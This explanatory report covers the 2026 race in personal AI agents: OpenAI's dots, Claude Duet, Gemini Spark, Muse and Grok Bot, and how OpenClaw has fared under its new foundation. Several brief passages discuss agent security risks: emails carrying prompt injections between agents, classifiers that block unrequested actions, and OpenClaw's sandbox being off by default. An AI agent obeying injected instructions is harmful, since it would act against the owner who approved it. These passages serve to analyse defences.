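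Astra is also the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Bonifacic (2026) summed up the launch as "Sure, seems safe" in the Engadget article *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

### The rollout

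OpenAI launched dots about seven and a half months after Altman's post and brought them to its $20 plan nine weeks later. The table draws on OpenAI's release notes, announcements, and help page *Getting started with your dot*, as well as Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access, or what changed | Conditions |
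|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Pro and Business Premium | Pro excluded the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland; owners had to create the dot on a computer |
| 29 September | Enterprise | A beta, off by default |
| About 9 October | Owners could create a dot on a phone | Only for people who already had access |
| 28 October | Texting with a dot | A beta for Pro users in the United States |
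| November | Some Plus subscribers | A test |
| 18 November | Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces by default | Administrators could opt out |
| 2 December | Plus worldwide, and wider access in Europe | Users had to be 18 or older |

OpenAI announced on 2 December that dots are on by default for Enterprise customers, but the help page dates that change to 18 November. Enterprise customers can use dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027, which gives administrators a reason to leave them on. Employees don't have to create one, though, and many people ignore tools they already have. Most staff at OpenAI's business customers were not using Codex in June.

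People on the Free and Go plans have no dot, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). Cost is a likely reason. If a dot checked its owner's affairs every half hour and read 2,000 to 5,000 tokens each time, as an economical OpenClaw heartbeat did, its 1,440 checks in a 30-day month would use 2.9 to 7.2 million tokens. At Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, the checks alone would cost $29 to $72 a month, compared with $20 for a Plus subscription.

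OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below its list prices, and it could check less often or use a cheaper model. The sum still helps explain why dots started on plans that cost $100 a month or more. Meta had made its own personal agent, Muse, free in some countries.

The slow start affects whether Altman was right to say "quickly". If he meant personal agents in general, most of OpenAI's individual paying customers waited nine and a half months for one, and free users were still waiting. That is slow by the AI industry's standards, though fast for a product that can spend its user's money.

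### Early reactions

John Voorhees of MacStories, a site about Apple products, set up a dot at OpenAI's launch event. A few days later, he was using it "more and more", he wrote in *OpenAI's Dots*. His first impression has some value as evidence, because people often abandon assistants after the first afternoon. But it covers less than a week, and OpenAI was not then counting dot use against subscribers' allowances.

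Keverenge was more reserved about the $20 Plus plan. Muse can watch eBay listings or point out missed emails for free where it is available, so she thought Plus made more sense for people who already did much of their work in ChatGPT. Their dots can use ChatGPT's memory, so they don't have to explain everything to a new app. That gives them a reason to keep one agent that already has their context, and little reason to want a team.

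### One dot for each person

By early December, each user could still create only one personal dot. According to Bonifacic's headline at launch, users would "soon" be able to control several. OpenAI had also introduced specialist dots for organisations, which it planned to bring to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing companies' agents. The limit of one fits OpenAI's description of a personal dot as "an extension of you". A single dot is easier to supervise because it keeps the owner's memory and permissions in one place. However, it doesn't allow the separation Steinberger wanted between an agent for work and one for private life.

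A dot that serves one person can leave that person's colleagues uninformed. Reynar gives the example of a supplier who emails a new renewal date to one employee when other people have to act on it. The employee's dot may pick up the date, but the colleagues' dots won't have it unless somebody passes it on. Reynar's company sells a workplace assistant, so he has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the gap is real. Specialist dots that serve a whole organisation might fill it.

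Dots with different owners could probably deal with each other indirectly, by email. Anna's dot can draft an email to Ben, and if Ben has connected his inbox, his dot can read it and draft a reply. Each owner approves what their own dot sends. This would be an exchange between two people's agents of the kind Steinberger described, but it would lack almost everything that Reef and A2A provide. Ben's dot would have no proof that a dot had written the message. The email would have no task number for checking progress, and it could carry a prompt injection as easily as any other email.

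Dots cannot text each other, because a dot can exchange texts only with its owner. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses soon, so that an owner can copy a dot into a discussion about a meeting and have it find a time that suits everyone. If two people on the same email both copied in their dots, the dots could start answering each other. They will need some limit on automatic replies, as agents on OpenClaw's Reef have.

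### Several agents elsewhere in ChatGPT

OpenAI built multi-agent work more directly into other products. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro, the most thorough setting in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, has been able to split a task among several agents that work in parallel. Users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open each finished part to see what the agent did. Anthropic had described a similar design for its Research feature 16 months earlier. Only Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, can use OpenAI's version, probably because it uses more tokens.

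OpenAI released Codex Cloud on the same day it launched dots. Codex Cloud gives each coding task an isolated workspace, and tasks can continue while the user's computer is asleep. Another new feature can start a job automatically when something changes in a connected app, such as when somebody posts in a channel. OpenAI had planned much of this before it hired Steinberger, so these releases are better evidence that it was carrying out an existing plan than that it had changed direction.

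In the weak sense, Altman's forecast came true almost word for word. Programmers can now request several agents through OpenAI's API. The menu beside *GPT-6.2*, an OpenAI documentation page about the company's newest models, lists "Multi-agent" under "Core concepts", next to basics such as streaming and counting tokens.

By a stricter standard, multi-agent work is core only if many customers would miss it. If OpenAI removed it, many Codex users would miss it, since about a third of them were already running several agents at once in June, but most ChatGPT users would not notice because so few of them used Codex.

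Dot owners fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's December announcement gave five everyday examples of what a dot can do: catch a rise in an internet bill, claim a refund on a television, watch for apartments, rearrange volunteers' shifts, and build a website with a launch video for a small business. A single agent could handle the first four. Only the last clearly gains from handing part of the work to Codex, though Codex could build the website without a dot. OpenAI's examples for work, such as updating a presentation or writing and testing a change to an app, follow a similar pattern.

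The personal agent therefore became central to ChatGPT faster than multi-agent work did. Dots have their own tab in the redesigned mobile app and come with every individual plan from Plus upwards. Agents interact with each other mostly out of the user's sight, to complete larger jobs.

### Steinberger's part

Altman hired Steinberger "to drive the next generation of personal agents", and OpenAI then released personal agents called dots. They resemble OpenClaw in several ways.

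| | OpenClaw | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Clawd, the lobster persona of Steinberger's own assistant | A fuzzy character that the owner names |
| Where it runs | The user's machine | A cloud computer that OpenAI provides |
| Model | The user's choice | GPT-6 Astra at launch |
| How the owner reaches it | WhatsApp, Telegram and other chat apps | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams, calls and, for some, texts |
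| Work nobody asked for | Regular checks of a list | Background reading of connected apps |
| Handing work on | Subagents and other coding agents | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The similarities are circumstantial evidence that Steinberger influenced the design. OpenClaw's best-known idea was an assistant that has a personality, works through chat apps and starts tasks by itself, while OpenAI's earlier agents had mostly waited for requests. But OpenClaw was famous and open source, so by September anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta could have borrowed the idea. Meta, which did not employ Steinberger, released Muse before OpenAI launched dots.

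Some evidence suggests that other people had a large part in dots. Thibault Sottiaux, who had argued in March for bringing coding agents to billions of users, announced the October update that brought dots to phones. The connection between dots and Codex follows naturally from his argument and from OpenAI's plans before the hire. The job title and the resemblance are not enough to separate Steinberger's contribution from theirs, which would require an account from him or OpenAI of who designed what.

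OpenClaw lets users decide how much risk to take, whereas OpenAI keeps a dot's computer on its own servers and requires approval for purchases. One would expect these changes from an attempt to make OpenClaw safe enough for Steinberger's mother. They also tie a dot's owner to one company, which OpenClaw was designed to avoid.

Steinberger's best-known activity at OpenAI is his use of its models. He claimed to have used $10 million of tokens in one month, enough to pay for 500,000 monthly Plus subscriptions. At Astra's list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, $10 million would buy about 960 billion tokens if 99% of them were input. The other 1%, about 9.6 billion tokens, would be text that the agents wrote.

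The sum measures computing rather than results, and it doesn't show how many agents he used. At 100 tokens a second, about 37 agents would have to write nonstop for a month to produce that much. At ten times that speed, which was part of what drew him to OpenAI, about four could do it. The total could have come from a large team of agents or from the four to ten he was already running in January.

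## How do Anthropic and Google compete with OpenAI on agents?

By early December 2026, Anthropic and Google each had a personal agent competing with OpenAI's dots. Anthropic had started with agents for coding and office work, where it was strongest, while Google already ran the email service, calendar and browser that many people would want an agent to use. Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, was still a preview with a waitlist, but Google had just made its agent, Gemini Spark, free. Elon Musk's xAI had the most openly multi-agent product for individuals.

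### Anthropic when OpenAI hired Steinberger

In February 2026, Anthropic was at least level with OpenAI in multi-agent software for programmers. Claude Code could already start subagents, and on 5 February, the day OpenAI launched Frontier, Anthropic added experimental "agent teams". One Claude Code session leads the team, and the others can message one another directly, so an agent testing a program can ask the agent that wrote it about a fault without going through the leader. This fits Altman's phrase "interacting with each other" better than a dot handing a job to Codex does, though every agent in the team still works for the same person.

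Anthropic had also launched Cowork, its agent for office work, in January. In April, it said that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, according to Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*. That was twice as many as two months earlier, around the time OpenAI hired Steinberger. Not all of this money went on agents, but it gave Anthropic more reason to please business customers than any others.

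Subscribers who run many Claude agents soon reach their usage limits. According to *Claude Code Usage Limits* (Dubey, 2026), Claude plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, and chats and all coding agents draw on the same allowance. Four equally busy agents use it up about four times as fast as one. Dubey's web agency, which works on more than a hundred plugins and websites, copes mainly by giving simple jobs to cheaper models rather than buying a bigger plan.

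### Why Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw

OpenClaw brought Anthropic customers because many of its users ran it on Claude. It also caused trouble for the company because some of them connected it to a fixed-price monthly Claude subscription instead of paying for each token through Anthropic's API.

Anthropic cut off outside tools' access to Claude subscriptions in stages, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). Early in 2026, it changed its servers so that OpenClaw and several other tools suddenly stopped working with subscriptions. In mid-February, it revised its terms to allow subscription logins only in Claude Code and on Claude's own website. The full ban took effect on 4 April.

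Anthropic told subscribers by email the evening before. According to Techyes' *Anthropic openclaw claude subscription ban*, Steinberger said that he and Dave Morin, an OpenClaw board member, had "tried to talk sense into Anthropic" but only delayed the change by a week. Claude remained available in OpenClaw, but Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explained that users had to pay through the API or a new pay-as-you-go option. The Decoder reported that Anthropic gave affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

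Anthropic's stated reason was that outside tools put an "outsized strain" on its systems, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use Claude and was giving priority to customers who used its own products.

The Next Web (2026) estimated that one copy of OpenClaw running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, while Anthropic's most expensive subscription cost $200 a month. Such heavy use can't have been typical. 凤凰网 estimates that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running, and if each had used $1,000 a day, the total would have been about $49 billion a year.

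Anthropic's argument holds even at a much lower figure, though. OpenClaw's wasteful early heartbeat could use nearly five million tokens a day. At $10 per million, OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra input, that would cost about $50 a day, or $1,500 a month, before the agent did anything useful. A provider can offer a fixed price if light users offset heavy ones, but an agent that runs constantly makes almost anyone a heavy user.

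Techyes raised another possible motive. Steinberger now worked for OpenAI, and Anthropic may have wanted subscribers to use Cowork instead of OpenClaw. Rivalry over the hire cannot have been the original cause, because Anthropic had begun blocking outside tools before Altman announced the hire. But subscriptions still covered Claude Code, which can also work for hours at a time, so Anthropic was limiting whose software people used as well as how much computing they used. It may have had a technical reason to treat Claude Code and OpenClaw differently, since it can adjust Claude Code to resend less text but cannot do the same with OpenClaw.

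OpenClaw's founders accused Anthropic of locking out open source. In July, a developer complained in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) that he could not use his Claude subscription with OpenCode, the coding harness he preferred. When he tried a third tool, it warned him that Anthropic would bill him for every token on top of his plan. He also pointed out that cloud companies such as Amazon and Google sell access to Claude only at API prices, so subscribers cannot use their plans elsewhere when Anthropic's servers fail.

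Anthropic has struggled to find a compromise. In June, it announced a separate monthly credit for agents, including those in outside apps, but suspended the plan two hours later. It said it was looking for another way to let subscribers use agents. By October, its help centre had a page called *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, so it had apparently returned to the idea in some form.

OpenAI faced the same pressure. It added a $500 monthly plan and reduced the allowance on its $200 plan on the day it launched dots, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Existing $200 customers could temporarily keep their old limits.

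### Claude Duet

Anthropic moved towards an always-on agent during the summer. Claude Tag, introduced in June, can follow discussions in Slack and return to unfinished tasks. In September, Anthropic merged Cowork with ordinary Claude chats for individual subscribers, and in October it did the same for large companies. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) explains that longer jobs now run in Anthropic's cloud, so they continue after the user closes their laptop. One customer said his clients had kept asking which Claude to use.

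Anthropic announced Duet on 21 October, three weeks after OpenAI launched dots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent for "professionals and small business owners" that sends a short briefing each morning, watches connected apps during the day and sends a message only when something needs attention. Duet uses Claude Opus 5.5. In an example on the product page, *Claude Duet*, it has filled in a county health permit form for an imaginary café owner who is about to open a branch in Chicago, and the owner only has to approve the $640 fee. It has also drafted refunds for 27 wrong deliveries and rebuilt a presentation for investors. The page presents all this as one conversation with a single agent.

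Duet checks with its owner before acting on their behalf. A separate AI classifier reviews its actions to block steps the owner didn't ask for, and another checks each message for sensitive information. Duet never sees the owner's passwords. These protections resemble the ones OpenAI built for dots. Anthropic also hired an outside firm to try to break in. But classifiers make mistakes, and testers cannot try every email an agent will read after its release.

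Duet is currently included in the Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic has not announced later pricing. It shares its usage limits with ordinary Claude chats, so its background checks use up the owner's allowance even when the owner sends no messages. To save usage, it checks connected accounts only every few hours, according to Shao. At one check every three hours, it would make 8 a day, compared with 48 for an agent that checks every half hour. Checks that far apart can catch an unpaid invoice but are too infrequent for emails that need an answer within the hour.

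Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for programmers, is frank about the name. It says such an agent "is not actually 'always on'" but spends most of its time asleep. Five parts make it seem continuous:

- an **event inbox** that stores new emails, scheduled jobs and other triggers until the agent can deal with them;
- **timers** that wake the agent;
- **memory** that carries information from one period of work to the next;
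- **permissions** that limit what it may do;
- an **outbox** that delivers its work to the user.

Without the inbox, two emails that arrive together could start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an email. OpenClaw's message queue solves part of the same problem.

The guide attributes the return of always-on agents to better judgment and falling costs. On one test of long coding jobs, Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than its predecessor, so the same money would pay for about four and a half times as many. On ordinary work, it cost 40% less. Anthropic chose the test, and savings on coding may not carry over to tasks like watching an inbox. But if the saving is nearly as large for personal agents, the costs that led Anthropic to cut off OpenClaw have already fallen considerably.

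Anthropic's *Release notes* list no wider release of Duet by 30 November. That month, Anthropic added features to the main Claude app, which can now join Google Meet calls as a visible participant, link to American subscribers' bank accounts, and operate desktop apps for some business customers. Duet's slow release may reflect a shortage of computing power. Anthropic admitted in April that a shortage was affecting its service, but it has not linked the Duet waitlist to one.

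### Google's Gemini Spark

Google unveiled Gemini Spark in May 2026, more than four months before OpenAI launched dots. Spark could draft emails, manage a calendar and complete tasks in the background. Fortune (2026) grouped it with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents as products mainly for office work, in contrast to Meta's emphasis on the home.

Google gradually widened access to its Gemini Spark agent. By mid-July, AI Ultra subscribers could use Spark wherever the Gemini app was available, except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria, according to *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you and is faster* (Gangwar, 2026). By early August, it was available in 160 countries, still excluding most of Europe, according to *Gemini Spark* (Belfiore, 2026). On 18 November, Google made Spark free, at least in some places. *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto,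 2026) reported that it could shop, call businesses and manage the user's day.

Spark also became less of a separate product. In August, Google added it to Gemini Live, its voice assistant. Gemini now chooses the right tool itself during a spoken conversation (石井, 2026, *新機能4つ！「Gemini Live」Gemini Spark統合など展開*). In October, Google combined Spark with the main Gemini chat (Li, 2026, *Gemini 'Task' redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already combined products in a similar way, so all three apparently concluded that people want to state a task without first choosing an agent.

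Users can save instructions for repeated jobs as Skills, much as they can in OpenClaw. Begeek's *Gemini Spark* (2026) called the idea attractive but warned that Spark still needed a person to supervise it.

Google's separate product for companies, Gemini Enterprise, lets employees build agents and connect them to the company's data. It launched in October 2025, about four months before OpenAI's Frontier. Google also designed the A2A protocol. Its multi-agent work is therefore mostly for businesses and programmers, as OpenAI's was in February.

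### What Google gains from Gmail, Chrome and Android

In May, Axios (2026) suggested that if agents operate software for people, technology companies could compete less on pleasant interfaces and more on control of the data, permissions and APIs that agents need. Google is unusually strong in all three.

Suppose Anna asks Spark to book dinner with Ben. Her Gmail may contain the confirmation from the last restaurant they liked, and her Google Calendar shows which evenings she is free. Spark can use her accounts and passwords in Chrome, so it can book through a website where she is already a customer. If the restaurant has no website, Gemini can phone, whereas Steinberger had imagined his agent hiring a person to do that.

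A dot can do much of this, but it takes more setup because its owner has to connect her email and calendar. She also has to give permission before it fills in a password. OpenAI no longer has a browser to compete with Chrome, but alongside dots it launched ChatGPT Space, where people and agents can edit the same documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Forlini saw Space as a possible step towards competing with Google Workspace.

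Android gives Google a further advantage because Google decides what other companies' apps may do in the background and which assistant comes with the phone. A competitor's agent on Android is an app that has to ask for permissions under Google's rules. On an iPhone, Gemini is subject to Apple's rules. Apple's assistant, Siri, was not yet really an agent in September, according to *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026), but its place on the iPhone still lets Apple compete.

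Google's advantage is convenience more than exclusive access. Duet connects to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins. Google could make such connections harder, but doing so would annoy its business customers and give competition authorities a reason to intervene. An agent not owned by an email provider also suits people who work across Google, Microsoft and Slack.

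Google's early access to so much personal data hasn't clearly won it the market either. Google unveiled Spark months before Meta or OpenAI launched a comparable agent, yet reporters presented dots in September as an answer to Meta. Price is one likely reason, since only some paying subscribers could use Spark until November.

### Muse, Grok Bot and Instinct

Meta launched Muse on 8 September. Users give the agent a name and an avatar and talk to it in something like a text thread. It runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse is very close in design to OpenAI's dots, and the main difference was the audience. Meta offered Muse to its enormous base of ordinary users and reached the top of the download charts, while OpenAI began with subscribers on expensive plans, mostly developers, according to Fried.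 Each company soon moved towards the other's audience. Meta connected Muse to software for small businesses on the same day that OpenAI launched dots, and OpenAI later brought dots to its $20 plan.

Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter used it on any given day, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. He was speaking to investors and had good reason to choose flattering figures, but a daily count is more informative than downloads. Although Meta failed to hire Steinberger in February, it had an agent for the general public three weeks before OpenAI launched dots.

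xAI took a different approach with Grok Bot, which it released as a beta on 11 August. Users create several bots, each with its own name, job and memory. Conley (2026), in *Good Agents Never Sleep*, compares the app to a messaging service in which the owner can write to one bot or hold a group chat with the whole team. The bots share a computer in the cloud, complete with a browser.

The newsletter Quanta Bits (2026) describes how its writer started with a single "Chief of Staff" bot and added others as real jobs came up, including one for finances, one for technology research and one for books. When he finished a book, his Book Advisor, an xAI agent, gathered his notes, asked OpenAI's Codex agent to write the final entry and saved it in his notes app.

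Of the personal agents on sale in 2026, Grok Bot came closest to Steinberger's idea of having separate agents for different parts of his life. It arrived seven weeks before dots, which still allow only one personal agent per user. OpenAI plans to sell extra dots and eventually let teams of them work together, so it seems to see some demand for this arrangement. Grok's bots share a computer, which avoids part of the problem Walden Yan described, because one bot can open another's files instead of relying on a short message. The owner has more to supervise, though, and xAI designed the bots' avatars to show whether each one is working, waiting, blocked or finished.

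It is hard to tell whether many people want a team of agents. Conley counted more than 24 million views of four popular posts about Grok Bot, but Musk wrote one of them, and viewing a post takes even less effort than starring a project on GitHub. The Quanta Bits writer is one enthusiast who already used several AI tools, and a single agent with good notes might have managed his finances and reading list equally well.

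Instinct, a start-up, instead made its assistant as simple as possible. *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (Heath, August 2026) described it as an invite-only service used by text message, and reported a rumour that the small team was raising money to buy computing power and admit more users. In September, Fried and Forlini both listed it among dots' competitors. It lacks Google's data and Meta's audience. Sacra's *ChatGPT Narrows Instinct's Edge* argues that ChatGPT can already browse, log in to websites and repeat tasks on a schedule, so Instinct needs to become indispensable for a particular daily routine. Cognition, the maker of Devin, had already bought Poke, a similar service.

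### The three companies compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | Dots, launched 29 September 2026 | Claude Duet, a preview since 21 October 2026 | Gemini Spark, unveiled in May 2026 |
| Who it is for | ChatGPT's paying users, at first mostly developers and businesses | Professionals and small-business owners | Gemini users, especially for email, documents and calendars |
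| How many agents work together | One personal dot, which can hand work to Codex; several in Codex and GPT-6 Pro | One Duet; subagents and teams in Claude Code | One assistant for the user; several in products for businesses |
| Where the work happens | OpenAI's cloud | Anthropic's cloud; Claude Code can also run on the user's computer | In the background, and in the user's Chrome browser |
| Dealing with outside agents | Frontier can manage other makers' agents; dots can exchange emails | Duet connects to apps, not directly to other people's agents | A2A for businesses; Spark uses websites, and Gemini can phone |
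| Price in early December | From $20 a month | Part of the Pro and Max plans, by waitlist | Free in some places |
| Published evidence of use | More than 5 million weekly Codex users in June; no figure for dots | More than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year in April; no figure for Duet | No figure for Spark |

Google has the clearest advantage in price. It can fund Spark from its other businesses, and it gains if people spend more time in Gmail and Chrome. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on customers paying for AI, so they would find it hard to give everyone an agent that works all day. Anthropic has already found that a fixed subscription may not cover the cost of one.

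Anthropic looks weakest in personal agents and strongest in coding and business, where its customers can afford to run several agents at once. Shao thought Duet might be partly meant to keep subscribers from handing their daily errands to a competitor's assistant. That seems right, because somebody who uses Claude at work but a dot for email may eventually give the dot some of their work too.

All three companies sell multi-agent systems to people who write software or manage a business, and mostly offer everyone else a single assistant. Their personal agents have little need to work with other people's agents, because they can use ordinary email and websites and, in Gemini's case, the phone.

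There are too few published figures to say who is winning. Only Meta has said how many people use its personal agent each day. When Duet appeared, CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* called Muse and dots "already popular with consumers", but an individual then needed a plan costing at least $100 a month to have a dot.

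## Did OpenAI keep its promise to support OpenClaw?

OpenAI has kept its promise to support OpenClaw, as far as outsiders can check. A non-profit foundation now looks after the program, anyone can still use and change the code, and OpenAI provides money, staff and access to its models. It has not published how much it gives, though, and the person who makes the main decisions about OpenClaw works for OpenAI.

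### Setting up the foundation

When Steinberger announced his move in February, Willison noted that Steinberger planned to transfer ownership of OpenClaw to a new, independent foundation. The transfer took about five months, and the project depended on volunteers in the meantime. In *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, Osawa and Drew described the volunteers trying to keep up with the project's demands while deciding whether it should remain an experiment or become a tool that companies could rely on.

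The foundation was almost ready by 17 April, according to *OpenClaw Foundation*, cussid-huaz's notes on a talk Steinberger gave that day. The American banking system, which Steinberger called "slow and very confused when you're not American", was holding it up. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation is undated, but it probably appeared in July, since it says the next community event is on 11 August.

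The foundation is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. It has no shareholders, so OpenAI cannot buy it as it would a company, although a charity can still sell or license what it owns. It started with ten full-time staff from OpenClaw's community. Six are engineers, and the other four handle partnerships, finance, community and hiring.

### Who makes the decisions

According to the announcement, Steinberger still runs the project: "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The foundation's job is to provide governance and stable funding and pay the staff. Steinberger signed the announcement with Dave Morin, an investor who was the first board member from outside the project. The announcement does not name the rest of the board or explain who could overrule Steinberger.

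OpenClaw compares the foundation to the organisations behind Linux, Apache and Mozilla, and wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral ground for every lab's models. The comparison with Linux is weakest on who pays the leader. Steinberger has the last word on OpenClaw but depends on OpenAI for his job, whereas the Linux Foundation pays Linus Torvalds, who has the last word on Linux's code, so he does not depend on a company that sells it.

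Steinberger has reasons to protect the project's independence. He made open source a condition of joining any company, and he is rich enough to leave OpenAI. Morin has said that the foundation will keep OpenClaw independent wherever Steinberger works, but its ability to do so won't be tested until Steinberger and OpenAI disagree.

### What OpenAI and others provide

OpenClaw says OpenAI lets the project use its models, has provided its Codex Security tool to find weaknesses in the code, and is a major donor. OpenAI has also set up a team called Claw Labs, led by Steinberger, to work on "shared product improvements". The phrase suggests that OpenAI's own products benefit too.

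Other organisations also contribute:

| Supporter | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A donation, model access, security tools and the Claw Labs team |
| University of Michigan | The largest donation, and a research institute for agents |
| Nvidia | NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's open models and added security |
| Microsoft | Improvements to the code, and work on a Windows app |
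| Tencent | Full-time maintainers for security, stability and the ClawHub skill registry |
| Red Hat | A dedicated team that includes a core maintainer |

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, announced its sponsorship of the OpenClaw Foundation on 9 September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

OpenAI is therefore not the largest donor, but its model access may be worth more than any donor's cash. At an assumed $200,000 each, the ten employees would cost $2 million a year. Steinberger claimed to have used $10 million of tokens in a single month. If a tenth of that was for OpenClaw and he kept up the same rate, OpenClaw's share would be worth $12 million a year at list prices, six times the cost of the staff. Nobody has published the real share, and the tokens cost OpenAI less than list price.

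The project also needs those models to handle its workload. Its August release, OpenClaw 2.0, contained more than 16,000 pull requests, most of them presumably made in the seven weeks since the previous release. That is up to 330 a day, or 55 for each of the foundation's six engineers. Volunteers and other companies' maintainers share the work, but people could not read that much code carefully without help from agents. OpenAI therefore has some influence over the project even if it never asks for anything, because without its models the foundation would have to pay for others or merge far fewer changes.

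### What the licence guarantees

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change or sell the code, provided they keep the copyright and licence notice. If OpenAI ended its support, or the foundation started making bad decisions, other programmers could fork the project, meaning they could take the latest version and develop it separately.

The licence does not oblige anyone to fix bugs, review contributions or keep future versions free. It doesn't require companies to share their improvements either. OpenAI could have put parts of OpenClaw into dots without publishing the result, as long as it included the licence notice. A fork would have the code but not Steinberger, the paid staff or the donated computing, so it might struggle to keep up.

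It would also need a new name. Producing OSS, a guide to running open-source projects, gives the example of Debian, a free operating system that included the Firefox browser under the name Iceweasel. Debian could freely use Firefox's code, but it couldn't use the name and logo on its own terms. OpenClaw's users followed it through several names in its first months, and another change would be a nuisance and an opportunity for scammers.

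OpenClaw's *Credits* page lists the OpenClaw Foundation as the copyright holder, so Steinberger appears to have kept his promise to hand over the code. Neither that page nor the foundation's announcement names the owner of the trademark. In January, OpenClaw reported that trademark searches had "come back clear", which only means they found no conflicting name. The trademark's owner can stop a sponsor from using the name for its own product. If Steinberger has not transferred the trademark to the foundation, that decision is up to an OpenAI employee.

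### OpenClaw 2.0

The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August, nearly seven weeks after the previous release. The gap was unusual, as the project had earlier published 106 releases in 230 days. OpenClaw credits version 2.0 to 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and says it contained about half of all the pull requests the project had ever accepted.

The developers wanted to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app. Setup now looks for AI access the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a model on the computer. The user can then finish configuring the agent by talking to it.

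The largest new feature is shared cloud sessions, which let a second person join an agent's work without losing what the agent has already learned. The owner can let a colleague read the session, suggest changes or take part directly, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026). Steinberger's team used the feature to build the release, and he wrote that coding agents on a single person's computer now "feel like relics of the past". This "multiplayer" work connects several people to one agent, so it differs from the multi-agent work Altman predicted, although a shared agent can still start subagents.

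OpenClaw's security improved, but users have to turn on many of the protections themselves. Version 2.0 added stronger sandboxing, roles with different permissions, and better records of what agents do. Franzen concluded that OpenClaw was increasingly addressing the concerns that led people to build more isolated alternatives such as NanoClaw, "but not necessarily by default". The sandbox was still off in new installations. OpenClaw also stored passwords and API keys unencrypted, so anyone who copied the files could read them.

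Another weakness of the controls on shared sessions is that they limit what each person may do in the conversation but don't restrict which files and networks the agent can reach. If Anna lets Ben give instructions to her agent, he may be able to access documents she never meant to share.

These defaults matter more now that installation is easier. In one of OpenClaw's own examples, a user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find the answer and send it, and "The Claw just does it." An agent that can do this has the full "lethal trifecta". An experienced programmer may know to turn on the sandbox first, but the people the simpler setup is meant to attract probably won't. OpenAI's security tool can find faults in the code, but changing the defaults is up to Steinberger and the project's other maintainers.

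### Models from OpenAI's competitors

OpenClaw still works with models from OpenAI's main competitors, and its developers have kept adding new ones:

- In May, *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.1* updated the settings for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- In July, OpenClaw (2026) added support for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Tencent's Hy3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.
- In September, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* let new users start with their existing access to either Claude Code or Codex.
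- OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* then added GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 together.

The May update also made a ChatGPT or Codex login the standard way to connect to OpenAI. The change favours OpenAI's subscriptions over its API, but it affects only people who have already chosen OpenAI, so it is not evidence of bias against other companies.

The biggest restriction on model choice since the hire came from Anthropic, which stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover OpenClaw in April. The newer setup can apparently avoid part of the problem by using Claude Code, which subscriptions do cover, although Anthropic decides what it will charge for. OpenAI benefited because users with a fixed monthly budget had a reason to switch to ChatGPT, but OpenClaw's developers kept Claude available.

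### Testing the sceptics' case

Gruber joked in February that OpenClaw would be as open as the "open" in OpenAI's name. OpenAI also began as a non-profit that promised openness, then stopped publishing its strongest models. A foundation with good intentions is therefore not enough to prove him wrong.

The record since February is better evidence, and so far it contradicts him. The code is still under the MIT licence. Willison counted 600 contributors when OpenAI hired Steinberger, and about eight months into the project Steinberger put the number at almost 3,000, according to The AI Corner. More than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change. Releases also continued, with *v2026.10.1* adding full backups and making installed skills easier to find. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) recorded work on publishing new versions as late as 11 November.

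The concern that OpenAI could weaken OpenClaw without closing it is harder to dismiss. OpenAI could move Steinberger to other work, save his best ideas for its own products or reduce the project's free use of its models. None of this would break the licence, and Altman's promise to "support" OpenClaw was vague enough to allow most of it.

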